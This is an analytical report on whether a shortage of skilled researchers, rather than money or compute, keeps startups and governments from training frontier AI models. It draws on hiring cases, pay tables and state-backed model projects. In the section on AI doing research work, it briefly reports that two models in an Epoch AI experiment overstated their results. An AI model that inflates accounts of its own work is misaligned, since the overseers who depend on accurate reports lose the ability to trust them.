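DeepSeek still had advantages that most startups lack. High-Flyer had bought thousands of Nvidia chips before ChatGPT came out, so young researchers could practise on large machines. China also produces many engineering graduates. DeepSeek was using methods that other developers had already shown to work, which requires less judgement than choosing a new direction. Its success is therefore strong evidence that startups can hire the people they need to follow leading developers, but much weaker evidence that they can hire the people they need to work at the frontier.

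### Meta's attempt to buy a team

Meta's experience with Llama 4 is close to a real version of the test. Meta already had more money and chips than any startup when the models disappointed many users in April 2025, so more spending on compute would hardly have helped. The problem could have been a lack of talent, but it could just as easily have been poor management or a wrong technical choice.

Meta responded in June 2025 by paying $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and putting Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its new frontier laboratory. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

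The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ranked it far above Llama 4 and close behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. So Meta had nearly reached the frontier about ten months after it began hiring. This suggests that money could solve most of its problem. But Meta also gave the laboratory more compute and reorganised its research, so hiring doesn't explain all of the improvement. In late 2026 the strongest public models still came from the other three companies.

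Very high pay didn't always keep people. Some recruits left Meta within weeks, and two of them went back to OpenAI. Kabir reported that in September 2026, a researcher whom Meta had hired with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion left after only a year. Such packages usually pay out over several years, so Meta probably didn't pay the full amount, but it lost whatever the researcher knew about its unfinished work.

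A startup that can't match Meta's pay may appear to face a shortage of talent when it is really short of money. If Meta paid 50 leading researchers $100 million each, in addition to the Scale deal, the total would be about $19 billion, or 13% of the upper end of its planned capital budget for 2026. For Meta this is an expensive but ordinary investment, especially as part of the money bought a share in a working business. A startup with $2 billion couldn't pay even the researchers, who would cost $5 billion.

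### Startups that lost their leaders

Large developers have repeatedly hired the people a startup was relying on to succeed. Inflection AI had raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million (around $9 million per employee), mostly to license its models.

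Inflection's staff may have left because they doubted it could keep raising enough money. It had very little revenue and would soon have needed billions more from investors. Lack of compute was not the reason, since Inflection had money at the time and was getting chips. Microsoft also hired almost the whole team at once, which let it acquire the team's shared knowledge as well as individual skills.

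Thinking Machines Lab lost three co-founders within about seven months of raising $2 billion. One joined Meta in October 2025, and two returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The company still had most of its cash, so a large fundraising round was not enough to keep them. The remaining staff may still be able to build a good model.

Daniel Gross, the co-founder and chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in mid-2025, after Sutskever had refused to sell the company to Meta. Sutskever told Patel that nobody else had left the company for Meta. The staff who stayed presumably had offers too, or could have got them. The press reports departures but rarely reports refused offers, so its coverage exaggerates how easily large companies can hire away a small laboratory's staff.

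These losses still make entry harder to justify. A newcomer might have a 20% chance of reaching the frontier if its founders stay and a 5% chance if they leave. If investors think the two outcomes are equally likely, its overall chance is 12.5%. In the entry model described earlier, the market would then have to be 1.6 times as large to justify the project as it would if the founders were certain to stay. Investors may respond by giving founders more shares that the founders lose if they leave early.

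### Why researchers follow compute

Researchers often care how many chips they will have, because they need them to test ideas and produce results that other people notice. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, said in 2024 that a Meta researcher had turned him down and told him to come back when he had 10,000 H100s. At a typical price of $2 an hour per chip, renting that many would have cost $175 million a year. When Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for Meta in July 2025, he promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher".

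This preference can make a lack of money look like a lack of talent. A startup that can't afford chips can't attract good researchers, and without them it can't persuade investors to pay for chips. Its founders may honestly report that they can't find people, but if someone gave them unlimited money for compute, the researchers would come, so the startup would pass the test.

A startup with fewer chips than its competitors could offer researchers higher pay to compensate. Suppose a researcher would give up $200,000 of yearly pay for each doubling in the compute available to them. A startup with 1/32 as much compute per researcher is five doublings behind, so it would have to pay each researcher $1 million more a year. For a team of 50, this would cost $50 million a year, much less than buying the missing chips. The lack of compute would prevent the startup from hiring the people it needs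 only if some researchers refused to work without enough compute at any salary.

A small startup can match or exceed a large lab in compute per researcher. Anthropic's research compute cost at least $4.5 billion in the first half of 2026. If 1,500 of its employees did research, each would have had about $6 million of compute a year. A startup that spent $500 million a year on compute and employed 50 researchers would have $10 million per researcher.

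But average compute per person doesn't measure how large an experiment one person can run. Anthropic can put several hundred million dollars of compute into a promising idea and still have plenty for everyone else. To do the same, the startup would have to stop nearly all its other research. Compute per person should therefore help a startup recruit people who want to test many ideas at a modest scale, but do little to attract those who want to train the largest model.

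### AI that does research work

A startup could need fewer researchers if AI did part of their work. Claude merges more than 80% of Anthropic's production code, and the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024, according to Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*. Researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret the results, so progress has not necessarily increased eightfold.

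Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else stays the same. The researcher would then get about 1.8 times as much done. Choosing and interpreting experiments, the hardest part of the job to learn, would take up 89% of their time, up from half. A startup would need fewer people, but they would have to be good at that part. This could explain why Anthropic still pays so much for staff even though AI writes most of its code.

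The best outside evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

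Anthropic's own statements also support this. Rijo reported that in early November the company told investors it might "imminently" meet its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Eight days later, Anthropic said in an amendment that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

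For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. After the models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models that had prior knowledge of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

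METR and Epoch AI can both be right because they measured different things. Anthropic's researchers choose the problems and can correct the AI when it goes wrong, whereas the models in Epoch AI's experiment had to find a new idea without that help. Together the findings suggest that AI makes a good team much faster but can't yet replace one. An actor with unlimited money for compute but no experienced researchers would still have trouble training frontier models.

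A follower should benefit more from AI than a newcomer that wants to lead. Most of what a follower has to do is already described in papers and public code, which are in the models' training data, and the newer models' better results in Epoch AI's experiment suggest that models use a method better when they have been trained on material about it. AI may therefore help today's followers as Megatron-LM helped GPT-3's imitators, but with a much wider range of tasks. One experiment on a single method is weak evidence for this, but DeepSeek had already shown that followers could manage without many veterans.

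At the frontier, AI assistance probably favours the companies that own the best models. They can use a new model for research before anyone else can buy it, and they may never offer some models to rivals. Their AI can also learn from years of internal experiments, including unpublished failures. When people leave, the remaining staff can still use some of their knowledge, so the company may lose less than it would have a few years ago.

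Outsiders also pay more than the leading developers for the same help from AI. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned more than $5 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. A startup that bought Claude at an average price would therefore pay over $5 for work that cost Anthropic about $1 of compute. The startup could run an open-weight model more cheaply, but that model would be some months behind. The leading developers also forbid customers, in their terms, to train competing models on the output they buy.

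Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan works, a startup could need fewer rare specialists and far more compute to run AI systems that do research in their place. Unlimited money for compute would then help that startup more than it would today, if someone were willing to sell it a good enough model.

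## Whether governments can hire the people they need

A government that wants to train its own frontier model has to recruit from the same small group of people as startups. It can raise the money for their salaries more easily than most startups, but its own rules on pay and hiring usually stop it from offering those salaries.

Most AI specialists who work directly for governments test models rather than train them. Their main employers include the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI). CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

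### The pay gap

The AI Security Institute offered £65,000 to £145,000 a year to researchers who attack models' safeguards to find weaknesses, in a *Misuse Red Team* vacancy that closed in September 2026. This is generous for the British civil service. At the top level, almost half of the salary is a special allowance for technical staff.

Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* (2026), an advertisement for someone in London to help develop its next models, gives a pay range of £260,000 to £630,000, according to a copy on a jobs board. The top and bottom of that range are each at least four times AISI's. The board mislabelled the employer, but the bottom of the range is consistent with another London research post at Anthropic, which had a base salary of £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares.

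In the United States, NIST's 2026 job posting *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* offered $121,785 to $197,200. The top of that range is the general limit on federal salaries. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice that limit (about $394,000), and senior researchers earn at least five times the limit (about $986,000). The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* gives a higher maximum for federal pay, around $250,000, but still calls it a fraction of what companies offer.

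The EU AI Office hires many of its specialists as contract staff. The European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) shows that EU bodies set the starting grade of contract staff by experience, and Fusion for Energy's *Remuneration* (2025) lists the pay for each grade. Together, these documents imply a basic salary of about €53,000 a year for a specialist with less than five years' experience and €77,000 for one with at least 17. The European Commission (2025) has also advertised better-paid temporary posts at the office, in grades with starting salaries from €74,000 to €175,000 a year on the official scale in EUR-Lex.

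| Employer and staff | Yearly salary | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, researchers | £65,000–£145,000 | No |
| Anthropic, training researchers in London | £260,000–£630,000 | Yes |
| CAISSI, technical staff | $121,785–$197,200 | No |
| OpenAI, average for all staff in 2025 | about $310,000 | Yes, about $2 million a year |
| EU AI Office, contract specialists | €53,000–€77,000 | No |
| EU AI Office, temporary staff | €74,000–€175,000 | No |

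EU staff do better than the table suggests because they pay a special EU tax instead of national income tax. In 2024, a specialist with two years' experience who moved to Brussels could take home about €4,180 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. But governments don't offer shares, and lower taxes don't make up the difference. AISI's best-paid researchers cost about £167,000 each, including pension contributions. The average at OpenAI's British subsidiary is £2.3 million, mostly in shares, or about 14 times as much.

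A testing agency could not afford to match such pay. Hiring 100 people at £2.3 million each would cost £230 million a year, more than three times AISI's whole budget. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

A government that had decided to train a large model could afford the staff it needs. A team of 100 on OpenAI's average compensation would cost about $240 million a year, or 7% of South Korea's planned $3.5 billion frontier budget. The obstacle is political, because ministers would have to defend paying an engineer many times as much as the prime minister. Pay limits are therefore not a talent barrier in the strict sense, since the people exist and the government can change the limits, as the UK partly did when it created AISI's technical allowance.

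Cash is also less risky than a startup's shares, so a researcher who would want $40 million of those shares to replace $10 million of lost Anthropic shares might accept $10 million in cash from a government. Hiring 100 such researchers would cost $1 billion, more than a quarter of Korea's planned budget. A government could more easily pay $10 million each to a few leaders than to a whole team.

Shares that recruits already own can also create conflicts of interest. NIST requires new technical staff to disclose their finances within 30 days and every year after that. US law generally bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own investments. Someone who joined from Anthropic might have to sell their shares or stay out of work that concerned the company.

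### Slow hiring, nationality rules and turnover

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) asked people to apply by 8 September 2026 for about 40 contract posts during 2027, all dependent on budgets the EU had not yet agreed. Applicants also had to register in a separate database and might have to sit a multiple-choice test. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months, while successful applicants could wait between four and sixteen months to start. Their contracts would last one year, and the Commission could extend them to six years at most.

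Governments can hire faster when they choose to. For its February 2026 vacancy, NIST used a power that lets agencies skip the usual ranking of candidates when there is a "severe shortage", and it closed applications after 20 days. But it warned that new staff might have to serve a one-year trial period. Those who did would lose their jobs at the end of it unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest.

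CAISSI accepts only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, and the EU AI Office accepts only EU citizens. This excludes many possible recruits, because AI laboratories hire from all over the world. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Security clearance is harder to get, since the lower levels usually require at least two years of recent UK residence and the highest usually requires ten. A frontier project would probably need clearance for many of its staff, because a foreign state would have good reason to steal the model.

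Changes of leadership make a government job riskier still. In April 2026, the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In November, the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Reuters relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A researcher would have to be very committed to give up millions of dollars in shares to join an organisation this unsettled.

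AISI's chief scientist and its research director have also left those posts, so turnover isn't only an American problem.

Neither agency seems to have been short of applicants in late 2026. None of CAISSI's teams was hiring at the end of September, and AISI had no research vacancies in November. An employer that couldn't find qualified people would normally keep advertising, so CAISSI, at least, more likely lacked money. If each employee cost $250,000 including overheads, CAISSI's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

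### What a state can offer

Some people accept much lower pay to work for a government. AISI's researchers include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute promises them early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and direct influence on policy. The EU AI Office can offer work that no company can, because it has the legal power to demand documents from developers, order them to correct problems and fine them. Governments can also give staff with security clearances access to secret data about weapons or cyberattacks.

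The Federation of American Scientists adds that many leading industry researchers have looked for university jobs, despite the drastic pay cut, for more freedom in their research. This supports the view that a public laboratory could attract some very good people. It is weaker evidence that a frontier training project could, because such a project would offer less freedom: it would have to keep much of its work secret and give most of its chips to one large run.

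Most of these attractions suit people who test models. AISI's red team looks for ways to make a finished model misbehave. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling* describes a job in London making sure the company's largest models train reliably and efficiently. The two kinds of work share some skills, but a person can be excellent at finding a model's weaknesses without having kept thousands of chips running for months. Developers might also stop showing unreleased models to a government agency that was building a competitor.

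The UK pays the people who test AI models at AISI more than the people it hires to train them. The Alan Turing Institute (2026), the national institute for AI and data science, advertised senior posts in "sovereign language modelling" at £96,000 to £115,000. For junior posts in the same programme, it offered £45,505 to £58,482 on two-year contracts and listed pre-training and distributed training among the desired skills. Even at the top of that range, a junior hire would earn less than a new researcher at AISI. The institute may find good academics on these terms, but it is unlikely to attract anyone who has led a large training run at a company.

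### Who built the state-backed models

Governments have supported several large models without hiring many of the builders as civil servants. The headcounts in the table are not strictly comparable, because BLOOM's includes volunteers who gave only a little time.

| Project | Who did the work | People | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, France, 2022 | BigScience volunteers, led by the company Hugging Face | more than 1,000 | One-sixth of the compute of Google's PaLM |
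| Falcon 180B, UAE, 2023 | A government-funded research institute | 14 named authors | One-fifth of the compute of GPT-4 |
| Apertus, Switzerland, 2025 | Two universities and the national supercomputing centre | roughly 100 | One-sixtieth of the compute of Grok-3 |
| National model competition, South Korea, from 2025 | Groups of companies and universities | no comparable count | Below its target of 95% of the leaders' performance |

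Falcon, a model from the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, is the best evidence that a state can build a capable team. The institute can recruit foreigners and isn't tied to an ordinary civil service pay scale. The Falcon paper lists 14 authors, compared with a core team of about 25 for GPT-3. Several had come from a French startup, and they trained the model on chips rented from Amazon. A small group with enough money could therefore get within a factor of five of the largest known training run, which OpenAI had finished about a year earlier.

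The institute didn't keep that position. Three of the authors left to found a startup, Adaptive ML, and the institute's later Falcon models were much smaller. The institute may have lost people it needed, or the UAE may have decided that shares in American developers were a better use of its money. Both probably mattered, but the later models alone don't show which mattered more.

The largest version of Apertus has as many parameters as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and was trained on about as much text, so the two runs took a similar amount of computing and allow a rough comparison of the developers' skill. In the Swiss developers' own tests, Apertus matched the Llama model on general language understanding but did worse on mathematics and code. University researchers could therefore manage a training run of this size. Meta's staff may have been better at choosing data and refining the finished model,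 but the Swiss team also had different aims, leaving out text whose owners had objected and including far more material in small languages.

More talent wouldn't have brought Apertus to the frontier, because the team didn't have enough compute. The Swiss supercomputer, Alps, has about 10,000 suitable chips. Even if the team had used all of them for a full year at 35% utilisation, leaving none for other Swiss scientists, it could have done only about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a quarter of what xAI used for Grok-3.

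BigScience wanted BLOOM to be an open, multilingual model, and used slightly more compute to train it than OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Cottier thought the project had solved its talent problem by letting anyone join, so that the best contributors gradually took over the important work. It also relied on Megatron-LM and other free software. This approach is much less suitable for a secret or military model, and volunteers may not stay for the years of continuous work that a frontier developer needs.

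In South Korea, the companies that have competed for state support, such as LG, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage, already had research teams and could pay them as they liked. The three teams still competing share the state's $89 million loan of chips, so none has had close to a frontier budget. The competition therefore shows that Korea has people who can train respectable models, but it does not show whether Korea has enough of them for a project forty times as expensive.

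In all four cases, the builders had far less compute than the leaders, and in at least two they weren't trying to build the most capable model. These differences are enough to explain most of the gap. A shortage of people may have widened it, but none of the projects had enough chips to show whether its team could have done much more.

### Ways round direct hiring

A government can avoid its own pay rules most easily by paying a company to train the model, as Korea and Japan are doing. The company can offer market salaries and shares, and it can start with a team that already works well together. But most of the experience stays with the company, so the government has to pay again for the next model or hope the company still wants the work.

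A national laboratory keeps more of the knowledge in public hands. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federally funded research and development centre, a type of laboratory that a private organisation runs under a long-term contract with one agency. Such centres can recruit outside civil service rules. Caltech manages one of them, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which has landed rovers on Mars. Recent centres have taken 12 to 18 months to set up, and a frontier developer might release several models in that time.

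Being exempt from the pay scale doesn't help much without a larger budget. The federation compares its full-size proposal to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million a year, or about $186,000 per person for everything, including computers and offices. A centre with that budget could employ a few stars or several hundred ordinary engineers, but not a frontier team. The federation's proposal is for testing models and setting standards, which cost far less than training them.

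Universities are cheaper and often already have the people. The Swiss project drew on two of Europe's strongest technical universities. Doctoral students will work for low pay because they gain experience and publications, though they leave when they finish. A university can train one model well this way but would struggle to keep improving it for years with staff on short contracts.

Secondment, in which an employer lends its staff for a limited time, doesn't require people to give up their shares. AISI takes some staff on secondment, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offered places to guest researchers. Secondment suits testing and advice, but a leading developer has little reason to lend its best training staff to a competing project, and a government might not want them to take what they learned back to their employer.

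Abecassis and colleagues hope that a multinational project could persuade researchers to come home. They count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates how many might move, because it includes people who left decades ago and people who never left. Citations also don't show who can run a large training job. The founders of Mistral are a better example, since all three are French and had worked for DeepMind or Meta. But they started a company in which they own shares, which suggests that a government should fund such people rather than employ them.

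### Compute without in-house talent

Cottier suggested in 2022 that governments could play a larger role in AI by offering computing power and other resources, even if they lacked key talent. No government laboratory was directly involved in building the models he studied, which he took as a sign that governments preferred to fund teams that already had the skills.

BLOOM and Korea's competition support his view, and Apertus does too if the universities count as separate from the state. In each case a team used public computing to train a working model, and the officials who paid for the computing didn't need to know how to train one. But these models were all well behind the frontier, where published methods and free software supply much of what a team needs. No government has yet given an outside team as much compute as a leading developer uses.

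A government still needs some experts of its own to choose the team and judge the results. When the Korean ministry eliminated the team with the best benchmark score, it may have had good reasons, or its judges may have been unable to tell which team was strongest. Choosing the wrong team wastes a few months when the prize is $30 million of chips per team, but could ruin a $3.5 billion project. In the United States, an agency must show that it has enough expertise to evaluate a federally funded centre before it can create one. A few dozen well-paid specialists, about as many as work at a testing agency, would probably be enough, and they would be far easier to recruit than a full training team.

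### What would show that talent is the limit

Korea's planned frontier project could provide better evidence about hiring than any state-backed model so far, because it should have thousands of new chips and private partners that can pay market salaries. If important posts still stay empty for months, or chips sit idle because nobody can use them well, then a shortage of skilled people is limiting the project. Repeated failures of large training runs would also suggest this, as long as the hardware works.

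The fairest way to measure skill would be to compare the finished model with one that a leading company trained for similar purposes with the same amount of compute. A much weaker Korean model would suggest a lack of skill. If the two were about equal and Korea still trailed the frontier, more chips would help it more than more researchers. Governments could run a cheaper test by offering market pay for ten senior training posts and counting how many qualified people accept. If few accepted, even when the offer included good chips and several years of guaranteed funding, a larger budget alone would not solve the problem.
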